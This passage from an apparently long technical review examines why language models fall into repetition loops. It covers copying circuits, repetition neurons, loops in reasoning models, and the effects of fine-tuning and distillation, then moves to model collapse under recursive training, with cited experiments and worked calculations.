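2. With one copy in the text, nearly every word of that sentence becomes more probable than before. If each is now the top candidate in its turn, the sentence occurs again.
3. The second copy raises the probabilities further, so a third is likelier than the second was.

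Sampling makes the first repeat much less likely than greedy decoding does. If a sentence has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.5 of continuing the copy, greedy decoding may repeat the whole sentence, while pure sampling does so about once in a thousand attempts. But once the probability per token rises to 0.99, sampling completes the copy about 90% of the time. This would explain why nearly all the loops that Kwon and Zou found with sampling continued to the length limit.

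The origin of self-reinforcement is less clear. Only about 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia data repeat the previous one, so the model saw few loops in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut, which is to copy the next word from an earlier passage when the preceding words match. This is often a good guess because names and set phrases recur in human writing. A few real loops in the training data may also contribute. When Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial puzzle, making one example in a thousand a pure loop was enough to produce self-reinforcement.

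### Copying circuits and repetition neurons

Most language models today are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which process the information at the current position.

Some attention heads, known as induction heads, perform the shortcut that Xu and colleagues describe. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, an induction head matches the second "Ada" to the first and raises the probability of "Lovelace", the token that came next. In a loop, every token has an earlier copy followed by the same token, so the head always finds a match. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory that loops arise when induction heads dominate the prediction and suppress other heads' contributions.

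To find neurons involved in repetition, Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with about two to three billion parameters. They compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before a phrase began to repeat with its average over the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept growing as the repetition went on. The last layer contained the most of these neurons, and the middle layers contained a second cluster.

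Hiraoka and Inui then switched these neurons off at the point where a text had begun to repeat. This cut the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, while switching off random neurons had less effect. When they boosted the neurons in texts that had been free of repetition, many of the texts became repetitive. In one case the model finished its sentence and then started copying sentences from before the boost. This suggests that the neurons promote copying in general, not just particular easily repeated words. But boosting random neurons also made many texts repetitive, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network.

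*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports a similar result for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Activating repetition features increased repetition. The effect was strongest in a small version of GPT-2 and weaker in larger models.

Developers can't simply remove induction heads and repetition neurons, because models also rely on them to learn from examples in a prompt. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten labelled examples and asked it to tell patterned strings such as "XHXH" from random ones. They identified induction heads by feeding the model random sequences repeated four times and measuring which heads attended to the token about to recur. Removing three induction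 heads, out of the model's 1,024 attention heads, reduced the share of patterned strings it recognised by about 75% on the letter tasks. Switching off repetition neurons in the last layers reduced it by up to 60%. Switching off those in the middle layers did little harm to this ability and still reduced repetition in the model's writing.

But copying doesn't account for every loop. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) took 16,000 sentences from a large training collection, cut each to its first 50 characters, and had the model Pythia continue them under greedy decoding. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They then made a second set of prompts, each containing only the phrase from one loop, written twice. Both sets produced exactly the same repeated text, so they could compare what happened inside the network in each case.

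With the natural prompts, Pythia gave the looping phrase a high probability from the start. With the copied phrases, the probability began low and rose steeply. The experiment's design partly explains this difference, because Mahaut and Franzon kept only natural prompts that led to loops and started the other set from a single copy of the phrase. The attention heads are better evidence that the two conditions differ. Two heads promoted the repeated token in both conditions, but with natural prompts they reached full strength only after two rounds of the loop, once there was something to copy. Many other heads made small contributions to the natural loops, and none significantly suppressed them. In the copying condition, a few heads suppressed the repetition, more strongly with each round.

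The copying circuit seems to contribute little when a natural loop begins and more later on. This might partly explain why switching off repetition neurons leaves most repetitive texts unchanged. But Mahaut and Franzon estimated each head's contribution from its output and did not test whether removing heads stopped the loops.

### Models learn to repeat before they learn to vary

Models may copy so strongly because they learn to repeat words before they learn when to predict new ones. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 passages and tracked its top prediction throughout training. At first, about 90% of its predictions were words that had already occurred in the passage. With further training, it learned to predict new words where they belonged.

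Developers often stop training when a model's predictions on unseen text stop improving. In this experiment, that happened after about 1,500 steps, when the model still predicted far too many repeated words. Further training brought repetition close to the human level, but by then the model had memorised its 1,000 training passages and wrote incoherent continuations. That training set is tiny, and Guan and Huang warn that very large models may behave differently.

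Guan and Huang also measured how much earlier text the model uses. Its predictions of words that had already occurred improved with up to 160 tokens of context, but its predictions of new words stopped improving after about 50. They suspect that the model mostly learns how to vary its words within a sentence, and learns little about how to move from one sentence to the next.

To test this idea, they trained the same kind of model on three versions of Wikipedia text and counted loops under greedy decoding. With normal articles, 60.42% of outputs looped. When each training example consisted of 30 unrelated sentences, so that the model could learn nothing about moving from one to the next, 96.04% looped. When the sentences were unrelated and neighbouring ones also shared almost no words, 1.67% looped. The 96.04% result supports their idea, but that training text also repeated more words than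 normal articles did. In it, 32% of words had occurred in the previous 128 words, against 13% in normal articles. The experiment therefore can't show whether the unrelated sentences or the repeated words caused the increase.

### What sets off loops in reasoning models

Some loops in reasoning models begin when the model fails to make progress. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Up to 62% of a model's answers looped on these tasks, compared with at most 10% on competition mathematics. The best commercial models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped in about 5% of answers with reasoning mode on.

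Duan and colleagues distinguish loops of digits from loops of whole statements. Digit loops occurred in all kinds of models. Square roots and divisions often produce recurring digits, as in 0.0000, which soon fill the recent text and make the model more likely to repeat them. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, where their rate reached 45% on the tasks tested, while no ordinary open model exceeded 3%.

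Statement loops tend to start after the model fails to find a solution and keeps writing new attempts, often beginning with "But" or "Wait". In a comparison of 50 looping answers with 50 others, such words were unusually frequent just before a loop, and the model's attention to them was unusually high.

Models start repeating their reasoning before they repeat their wording. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of an answer into 200 groups according to the model's internal state at each sentence. Before any sentence recurred word for word, the answer kept returning to the same few groups, making the same points in different words. A simple detector based on this pattern predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average more than 1,300 tokens ahead, but it also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal answers.

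Once the exact wording repeats, attention helps keep the loop going. The models attend mostly to the very beginning of a text and to the most recent tokens. When the recent tokens are all copies of one another, they receive even more attention, which makes another copy even more likely. This is probably the same self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured in an older model.

Whether an impasse leads to a loop also depends on the model. Pipis and colleagues describe a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got stuck on a problem about alphabetically sorted letter pairs, stating over and over that each word was a sorted pair. They cut its text off just before the final loop and had a larger model, whose answers the small one had trained on, continue it. Under greedy decoding, the larger model made good progress and didn't loop. This is only one example, but it shows that the preceding text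 does not force a loop by itself.

### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they apply to different stages of a loop. A highly probable sentence or an impasse can start the loop, and self-reinforcement then sustains it. Induction heads and repetition neurons do at least part of the copying.

The theory of Fu and colleagues, which treats text generation as a Markov chain, fits less well. Xu and colleagues object that the rising probability of a repeated sentence shows that models use distant context, which a Markov chain can't do. The deviations from the chain also don't average to zero, because they consistently favour the repeated words during a loop. The theory may still describe how a text first returns to an earlier word, but it can't explain why loops become harder to leave.

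Researchers also disagree about the root cause. Holtzman and colleagues attribute repetition to the nature of language, Yoshida and colleagues to contaminated data, and Pipis and colleagues to errors in learning. These explanations could all be partly right. Even a perfect model's most probable text would be unlike typical human writing, and errors in learning could explain why a small model loops far more than the larger one it learned from. Pipis and colleagues also found that smaller models in a family loop more, but Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size. In Duan and colleagues' own figures, the looping rate falls from 62% to 50% as one family of Qwen models grows from 7 to 32 billion parameters, while in another family it stays near 30%.

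Several research groups have tested their explanations by using them to reduce repetition, with varying force as evidence:

- Xu and colleagues trained a model on artificially repeated sentences so that each further copy became less probable. Repetition fell sharply without any loss in the model's ability to predict normal text. But penalising repetition should reduce it whatever the cause, so this says little about why it arises.
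- Guan and Huang penalised only the mistaken repetitions of a model at an early stage of training. Under greedy decoding, distinct-4 on Wikipedia text rose from 0.24 to 0.58, against 0.84 for human text. This is more specific support for their claim about early learning, though many loops remained.
- Fu and colleagues merged pairs of tokens in which the first strongly predicts the second, such as "de" and "crease", into single tokens. Repetition fell in both translation and ordinary text generation. The merging doesn't target repetition directly, which makes the result more telling, but it changes the evenness of the probabilities as well as the inflow.

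The evidence for repetition neurons is the most direct, because Hiraoka and Inui could both reduce and increase repetition by changing them. But they attribute only about 30% of the problem to these neurons and leave the rest unexplained. The claim that people avoid the obvious and the account of impasses are based only on observation. A model stuck for some other reason might also write "But" and "Wait" more often, and Duan and colleagues did not test whether suppressing those words would prevent the loop.

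## Does a model repeat more after fine-tuning on repetitive or model-written text?

One round of training can either increase or decrease how much a model repeats itself. The content of the training text seems to matter more than whether a person or a model wrote it.

### More repetitive text, more repetitive models

Li and colleagues tested the effect of repetitive training text using five collections of human writing: Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal texts, biomedical papers and other scientific papers. They sorted each collection by rep-2, the share of repeated word pairs, and divided it into six shards with equal numbers of words. They trained 30 small GPT-2 models from scratch, one on each shard. The six models for each collection continued the same test passages under greedy decoding.

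Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive shards wrote more repetitive text. Their output was also more than ten times as repetitive as their training text. Models trained on whole collections showed a similar gap. After training on all the Wikipedia articles, a model's continuations had a rep-2 of 47.05%, compared with 3.56% for human text.

Training and greedy decoding probably both contributed to the tenfold amplification, which would likely be far smaller if the same models sampled their text. GPT-2 looped in most of its texts under greedy decoding but hardly ever under pure sampling.

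The correlation could also have other causes. Sorting texts by repetition also sorts them by anything correlated with it, such as subject and length. For example, a table of football results written out as prose repeats more than an essay. Models trained on equally repetitive text from different collections also produced different amounts of repetition, so other properties of the training text matter besides rep-2.

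### Hiding the repeated words

To test for a causal link, Li and colleagues left the training text unchanged but limited which parts of it the model could attend to. Their method, repetition dropout, finds two-token sequences that occur more than once in a training text and, with a probability of 0.6, hides all copies of each one from the attention heads. The model still has to predict every word, including the repeated ones, but it often can't attend to an earlier copy. As a control, they trained other models with the same number of randomly chosen tokens hidden.

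The table gives the rep-2 of the models' text under greedy decoding:

| Training text | Nothing hidden | Random tokens hidden | Repeated tokens hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47.05% | 38.33% | 9.78% | 3.56% |
| Legal texts | 51.74% | 38.82% | 10.15% | 2.77% |
| Web pages | 73.96% | 63.43% | 25.24% | 4.53% |

Hiding repeated tokens reduced repetition far more than hiding random ones. Differences in subject or length can't explain this, because the models for each collection all trained on the same text. Repetition dropout also reduced repetition in fine-tuning. GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, had a rep-2 of 54.26% after ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia and 11.36% with repetition dropout.

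This is good evidence that models learn to repeat from the repetition in human text, but weaker evidence about the effect of the amount of repetition, which stayed the same throughout. Repetition dropout trains a model to rely less on copying, which should reduce repetition whatever its original cause.

Hiding the copies also made the models worse at predicting human text. On Wikipedia, perplexity rose from 21.98 to 28.26, compared with 23.50 when random tokens were hidden. Li and colleagues then examined 300 repeated word pairs in Wikipedia articles. Almost half were grammatical, such as pairs containing "the" or "of". About a quarter were tied to the article's subject, such as the name of the lobster species it described, and another quarter were set expressions such as "pair of". Only the subject pairs became noticeably less likely under GPT-2 when the earlier copy was hidden. Models therefore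 seem to learn copying mainly because it helps them predict words tied to an article's subject.

Li and colleagues argue that earlier remedies work because they, too, reduce what a model learns from repetition. When they retested Fu and colleagues' token merging on Wikipedia, merging every eligible pair lowered rep-2 from 47.05% to 41.91%. Merging only the pairs that recur within a text affected about a quarter as many words but lowered rep-2 nearly as much, to 43.62%. Merging an equal number of pairs at random raised it to 52.41%. These results weaken Fu and colleagues' claim that words with high inflow are themselves the cause of repetition.

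The argument works less well for ScaleGrad, a training method that penalises words already present in the text. Penalising all of them reduced rep-2 to 12.49%, and penalising only the repeated ones reduced it to 17.53%. But penalising an equal number of earlier words at random still reduced it to 22.97%, less than half the original rate, so most of the benefit did not depend on singling out repetitions.

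### A model-written dataset that reduced repetition

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three sets of instructions and answers. The first was Alpaca, a popular instruction-tuning dataset, the second was 50,000 Wikipedia sentences in the same format, and the third combined the two. They then had each fine-tuned model continue Wikipedia passages using greedy decoding.

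| Fine-tuning data | Rep-2 of the data | Rep-2 of the output | Rep-4 of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.79% | 38.52% |
| Alpaca | 5.54% | 15.08% | 8.93% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.67% | 41.63% | 32.29% |
| Wikipedia | 10.31% | 54.10% | 36.80% |

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built the *Alpaca* dataset by starting from 175 human-written examples and having OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 new instructions with answers. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on this text cut its rep-2 by about two-thirds, while fine-tuning on human-written Wikipedia text raised it. Whether a person or a model wrote the text therefore doesn't by itself determine whether fine-tuning increases repetition.

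The order of the results fits the idea that less repetitive data leads to less repetitive models, but there are only three datasets, and they differ in other ways. Taori and colleagues note that the original Alpaca model gives short answers because text-davinci-003 did. Short texts have lower rep-2 scores, and a model that has learned to stop early has less chance to fall into a loop, so shorter answers could explain part of the improvement.

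The result for the combined data is also hard to interpret. Rep-2 fell only to 41.63%, even though the data included the Alpaca examples. But the test passages came from Wikipedia and used the same format as the Wikipedia training examples, so the model may have treated them like those examples. It might have repeated much less on ordinary questions.

After training on Wikipedia, rep-2 rose by about six points, while rep-4 fell slightly. Training on Alpaca had a much larger effect and lowered both measures. None of the three fine-tuned models amplified the repetition in its training data tenfold. The output's rep-2 was 2.7 times that of the training data for Alpaca and 5.2 times for Wikipedia.

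### Fine-tuning towards and away from loops

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, built a dataset that allows a closer comparison, with a repetitive and a non-repetitive answer to each question. They took about 767,000 repetitive model-written answers, cut each one off after one copy of the repeating phrase, and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct continue it, with an instruction not to repeat the opening. They aimed for a total length within 20% of the original, so length should matter less here than in the Alpaca experiment. After filtering, they had about 756,000 pairs of repetitive and repaired answers, all written by models.

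They then fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the repetitive answers and another on the repaired ones. The rate of repeated three-character sequences was 0.723 after training on the repetitive answers and 0.372 after training on the repaired ones. These rates aren't comparable with rep-2 for words, because short strings such as "the" and "ing" recur in any English text.

The difference is large, but the two models did not get the same amount of training. The copy trained on repetitive answers took 100 steps and saw about 12,800 examples, less than 2% of the dataset. The other copy took 600 steps and saw about 76,800. With equal training, the difference might have been larger or smaller. Comparing two fine-tuned models also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from an increase in one and how much from a decrease in the other.

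Wang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only shows the model answers to imitate. They applied DPO both to the original model and to the two fine-tuned copies. The rates of repeated three-character sequences were:

| Training | Towards repetition | Away from repetition |
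|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.723 | 0.372 |
| DPO | 0.403 | 0.434 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.942 | 0.565 |

DPO alone had little effect on repetition, and the model trained towards repetition repeated slightly less than the one trained against it. After fine-tuning on repetitive answers, DPO towards repetition increased it further. But after fine-tuning on repaired answers, DPO against repetition also increased it, from 0.372 to 0.565.

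In a separate test, Wang and colleagues measured the probability that each model gave to existing repetitive answers. DPO training against repetition lowered this probability from 0.920 to 0.596, but the model still repeated more when it wrote its own answers. This suggests that a model can learn to rank two finished answers correctly without learning to avoid repetition as it writes.

Wang and colleagues mainly argue in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* that fine-tuning tends to rewrite the structure behind repetition, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses it. They identified a small set of neurons associated with repetition and compared their patterns of activity before and after training. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the overlap was about 0.7 after fine-tuning and 0.92 to 0.96 after DPO alone. However, DPO ran for only 60 steps at one-twentieth of the learning rate used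 for fine-tuning, so it had less opportunity to change anything.

### Students that loop more than their teachers

Wang and colleagues selected answers because they were repetitive, but training on an unselected sample of a model's text need not increase repetition. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, each token occurs in the data about as often as the model already predicts, so on average training should not change its probabilities. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) confirmed that one pass over such samples leaves the model about as uncertain as before, and found that two passes over text from nucleus sampling make it less uncertain.

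Developers often use distillation, which trains a small model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher. Pipis and colleagues found that students loop much more often than their teachers, although a student that learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop equally often. On 60 competition mathematics problems under greedy decoding, the teacher QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its answers. Its student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, and the 7-billion-parameter version of the student looped in 10%.

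The smaller student has about one-twentieth as many parameters as its teacher, so its size could explain part of the difference. Among three students trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, looping fell as size increased, from 76% of answers at 1.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. But size can't be the only factor, since the 32-billion-parameter student looped about nine times as often as QwQ-32B, which is the same size.

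Comparing models of the same size before and after such training avoids the problem. Phi-4, an ordinary chat model, barely looped on these problems. Phi-4-reasoning, a version fine-tuned on reasoning text from OpenAI's o3-mini, looped in 43% of its answers. Pipis and colleagues suspect that this is partly because reasoning text contains many restatements and returns to earlier steps. Reasoning models also write much longer answers than chat models, so loops have more chances to start.

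### How a student can learn to loop from a teacher that doesn't

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which errors in learning could cause loops, one of which involves steps that are hard to learn. Suppose at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p and restates a known fact with probability p. The correct step depends on the problem and is one of n possibilities, all equally common in the training text. The student can't tell which one fits, but restating a fact is always easy.

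Training pushes the student towards the probabilities that make the teacher's text most likely on average. If q₀ is the student's probability of restating a fact and qᵢ its probability of taking step i, training maximises:

p log q₀ + ((1 − p) / n) × Σᵢ log qᵢ

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best solution is q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p) / n. The student has to divide the probability of the correct step, 1 − p, equally among all n candidates, while restating a fact keeps its full probability, p.

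With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 0.70 and restates a fact with probability 0.30. The student also restates a fact with probability 0.30, but it splits the remaining 0.70 evenly among five candidate steps, giving each 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the most probable option, so the teacher always takes the correct step and the student always restates the fact. If restating it brings the student back to the same point, the student makes the same choice again and never leaves the loop.

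Three candidates would be enough to cause this, since each would get only 0.23. With two, each would get 0.35, and greedy decoding would pick one of them, though not always the right one.

The student in this example is as likely as the teacher to restate a fact, so under pure sampling both would do so in 30% of cases. But the student would take the correct step in only 14% of cases, compared with the teacher's 70%, so it would wander more before finding a solution. Under greedy decoding, the student loops because it hasn't learned the correct step well enough, which leaves restating the fact as its most likely choice.

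Pipis and colleagues tested the idea with a puzzle. A path leads from a start to a junction with five branches, and one branch ends at the goal. The training examples were walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each point and returned to the start with probability 0.3. A small transformer trained on these walks couldn't tell which branch to take. Under greedy decoding, it often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of puzzles, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, the model learned to choose correctly and stopped looping.

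Raising the temperature reduced the loops but did not supply the missing knowledge. When the training walks sometimes included wrong branches, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Similarly, the OpenThinker students rarely loop at high temperatures, but their answers remain longer than the teacher's.

Pipis and colleagues found some evidence of the same difficulty in a real answer. They returned to the problem about sorted letter pairs, on which OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck, and sampled 50 continuations from student and teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. This evidence comes from a single problem, however, and Phi-4-reasoning fits the account less well. It looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, often because it found the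 answer and then kept writing that it would present it.

The other proposed cause is a recurring error. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that they took one of the five branches at random and returned to the start only from a dead end. The transformer learned probabilities close to the correct 0.2 for each branch. But its top choice stayed the same in about 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, so greedy decoding kept entering the same dead end, and the model reached the goal in only 44.43% of puzzles. With sampling, it succeeded in about 99%, and at temperature 1 its walks were about as long as the teacher's.

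OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake several times. Self-reinforcement can strengthen such a loop, but it doesn't fully explain the preference for one branch in the puzzle. The transformer's second choice also stayed the same in about 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never adds the second choice to the text.

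A small change to the training text removed these loops. In another version, the walks had a 0.1 lower probability of taking a branch they had already tried. The model trained on them never entered the same branch twice under greedy decoding and solved every puzzle.

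## Why could repetition grow with each round of training?

When each new model learns from its predecessor's text, a small increase in repetition becomes part of the next training set, and the next model can add to it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe a wider process of this kind, model collapse, in which models first lose rare content and later stop resembling the original data. They attribute it to three kinds of error that build up over the rounds:

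- Statistical approximation error: every training set is a finite sample, so some rare words and phrases are missing by chance.
- Functional expressivity error: the model can't represent the true distribution, just as a single bell curve can't match data with two peaks.
- Functional approximation error: the training procedure doesn't find the best version of the model, which can happen even with unlimited data.

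Decoding can add its own bias. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that even a perfect model would write too much of what is most common if it used greedy decoding or beam search.

### Chance alone

If each model writes M words by pure sampling and the next model learns their frequencies exactly, each word's probability stays the same on average from round to round. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) compares this process to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is in a finite population.

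Variety still declines. One way to measure it is the probability that two independent draws give different words:

D = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

If two words each have probability 0.5, D is 0.5. In a sample of ten words, a split of 6 to 4 lowers D to 0.48, and so does a split of 4 to 6. These splits are equally likely, so neither word gains on average, but D falls either way. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, derive the expected decline:

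expected D after k rounds = D₀ × (1 − 1/M)ᵏ

With M = 1,000, D falls by about 1% in ten rounds. However, Seddik and colleagues treat each context (the preceding words that determine a prediction) separately, so M counts only the samples for one context. If a context occurs ten times in each training set, its D falls by about 65% in ten rounds.

Rare words are the most likely to disappear. A word with probability q is missing from a sample of M words with probability (1 − q)ᴹ. For q = 0.001 and M = 1,000, that is 0.37, even though the word should occur once on average. A model that learns the sample's word frequencies exactly then gives the missing word a probability of zero, so it never returns. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), a word that occurs c times in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−c/k). After ten rounds,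 this lower bound is more than 99.99% for a word that occurred 100 times, but only about 10% for a word that occurred once.

Shumailov and colleagues argue that a process like this must end with a single outcome. If every item in a sample happens to be the same, the next model gives that item a probability of 1, and every later sample contains only that item. The process can't leave this state and always has some chance of entering it, so with enough rounds it is certain to get there. The probability that a particular item is the one left equals its probability at the start. If this happened in every context, each would have only one possible next word, and the model would loop under pure sampling much as it does under greedy decoding.

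For M = 1,000 and a varied starting distribution, this takes between about a thousand and a million rounds on average, according to bounds that Seddik and colleagues derive. Their simulations suggest a figure near the lower end. The argument is therefore little help in predicting what happens in ten rounds.

Chance explains how very simple models lose words. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and on *Moby-Dick*. Each model predicted a word from the two before it. After the Darwin models had trained for 12 rounds on only their own samples, their training text retained 20% of its original rare words. A calculation based only on random sampling predicted the same figure and was within 3 percentage points in every round.

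These calculations assume that samples are independent, which isn't always true. *Break Step* (2026) describes a software setting that reuses the same random draws for every request in a batch and again in every round. The reuse quickly filled the training data with the same phrases. Without it, about 98% of four-token sequences in two models' text were still different in the third round.

### Low temperature

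A temperature below 1 adds a consistent bias. If each model learns its training text perfectly, every round changes the odds between two options in the same way:

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

Suppose a model repeats an earlier phrase with probability 0.60 and otherwise takes a single alternative. The odds of repeating are 1.5. Sampling at temperature 0.7 raises them to 1.5^(1/0.7), or about 1.78, so the next model repeats with probability 0.64. Over the following four rounds, the probability rises to 0.70, 0.77, 0.84 and 0.92.

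The exponents multiply, so k rounds at temperature T have the same effect as sampling once from the first model at temperature Tᵏ. Five rounds at 0.7 are equivalent to one at about 0.17, so even under pure sampling, the fifth model would write text close to what greedy decoding produces from the first.

The same arithmetic can also reduce repetition. If repeating starts at a probability of 0.40 and a single alternative has 0.60, five rounds lower the probability of repeating to 0.08. But there are usually many alternatives, and a low temperature favours the most probable single word even if the others are more probable in total. In the earlier example of an old word with probability 0.40 and ten new words with 0.06 each, one round at temperature 0.7 raises the old word to 0.60 and a second raises it to 0.83. Welleck and colleagues found that a model's top candidate is a word from the recent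 text more often than the human author's choice is, so this bias should tend to increase repetition.

Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*. In their setup, each output joins a growing dataset that still contains all the original data. At temperatures below 1, a single output almost always comes to dominate if the model learns well enough. At temperatures above 1, the outputs that survive become equally likely, which would turn text into nonsense. At exactly 1, sampling pushes the probabilities in neither direction.

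Low temperature can also produce loops in the strict sense. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2026) studies a Markov chain like the one in the theory of Fu and colleagues, with abstract states in place of words. Repeated sampling below temperature 1 drives each state towards a single successor, so the chain ends up repeating a fixed cycle. Benati, Londei and colleagues trained a small network on such a chain with ten states, adding 5,000 new symbols sampled at temperature 0.7 in each round and keeping all earlier data. Over 5,000 rounds, the network's predictions moved steadily towards fixed cycles.

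They then repeated the experiment with a small language model trained on novels. Its error on other novels grew about 90 times as fast per round at temperature 0.7 as at 1.0. The difference shows how much faster a consistent bias can increase error than chance can, though this error doesn't measure repetition.

### Cutting off the tail

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists very small values of p in nucleus sampling and k in top-k sampling among the settings that remove rare events from the training text.

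Suppose a model gives four possible next words probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With p = 0.95, nucleus sampling keeps the first three, which add up to 0.95. The next model's training text therefore never contains the fourth word in this context, and the model learns probabilities of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16 for the other three. In the second round, the first two words add up to only 0.84, so nucleus sampling keeps all three.

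The process takes longer when many words are possible. If 100 words are equally likely at the start, 64 remain after ten rounds. The process stops only when every remaining word has a probability above 1 − p, or 0.05 here, so at most 19 words can remain at that point. Truncation alone therefore narrows the choice of words at each point but doesn't reduce it to one.

Combining truncation with a low temperature does. The table shows the probability of the first of the four words, again assuming perfect learning:

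| Sampling in every round | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling (average) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The low temperature makes the less likely words even less likely each round, until they fall below the cut-off. The fourth word disappears in round 1, the third word in round 3 and the second word in round 5.

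### Errors in learning

The effects of learning errors build up steadily only if the errors are in the same direction each round. If repeating starts with a probability of 0.05 and a training error raises the odds by 10% in each round, the probability reaches 0.12 after ten rounds. A consistent error can therefore make a rare behavior common, whereas low temperature strengthens only what is already most probable. Sampling at temperature 1 does nothing to counteract such errors, so these errors determine the long-run result in the analysis by Marchi and colleagues.

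Shumailov and colleagues point out, however, that a model's limited expressivity, without the other errors, does damage only once. A single bell curve fits data with two peaks poorly, but a second bell curve fitted to its output can match it exactly.

Some errors may favour repetition in every round. Guan and Huang found that models learn to repeat words before they learn when to use new ones, so developers who stop training early each time might keep introducing the same bias. Pipis and colleagues describe a student model that restates a fact because it can't learn the correct next step. If that student generated text with greedy decoding, the next model trained on the text would also learn to restate the fact.

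### Filters that select text

Developers often filter model-written text before training on it, and the filter can change how much repetition ends up in the training data. Suppose 5% of texts are repetitive, and a filter keeps 60% of these but only 50% of the others. If each model's output is as repetitive as the data it was trained on, the repetitive share reaches about 25% after ten rounds. If the filter instead kept 50% of the repetitive texts and 60% of the others, the share would fall below 1%.

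A filter that keeps text with low perplexity is likely to select for repetition, because loops are very easy to predict. Le tested such a filter on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, for ten rounds, sampling at temperature 1. When Le kept only the half of the text with the highest probability under the model, the model's later output had 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 when Le kept a random half. The same kind of filter did no more harm than random selection in the simple models trained on Darwin and Melville, where it distinguished less sharply between texts.

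*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a related result for text or images that people select by preference. If each model trains only on the selected outputs, the average preference score rises to its maximum and the differences in score disappear. The outputs could still differ, since many different texts could share the top score. Riis also concludes that selection can preserve rich structure if it rewards quality, correctness or novelty rather than what is already common.

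### Confidence in a model's own text

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues argue that overconfidence drives the feedback between rounds. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and measured the probability it gave to each token in its own text and in text it hadn't seen. The probabilities were clearly higher for its own text. The original model, before fine-tuning, showed no such difference, so the generated text wasn't just easier for any model to predict. They attribute the gap to errors in learning and to greedy decoding. Greedy decoding alone would produce some of it.

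*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar effect in chat models. Five models read answers to the same 20 questions, and each was least uncertain about what came next when reading its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, so it probably doesn't explain the gap in the much smaller Llama model. The paper also reports that a model's uncertainty falls as it writes at a low temperature but stays roughly level at temperature 1. Long texts written at a low temperature may therefore be even more predictable than the simple formula implies.

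A model's overconfidence grows from round to round when decoding makes likely tokens more frequent than the model predicts, or when errors in learning keep raising those tokens' probabilities. Training on text sampled exactly from the model's predicted probabilities leaves its confidence unchanged on average. Shumailov and colleagues note that a model's own text generally produces only very small adjustments in training, so one might expect moderate changes.

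### What the simple models leave out

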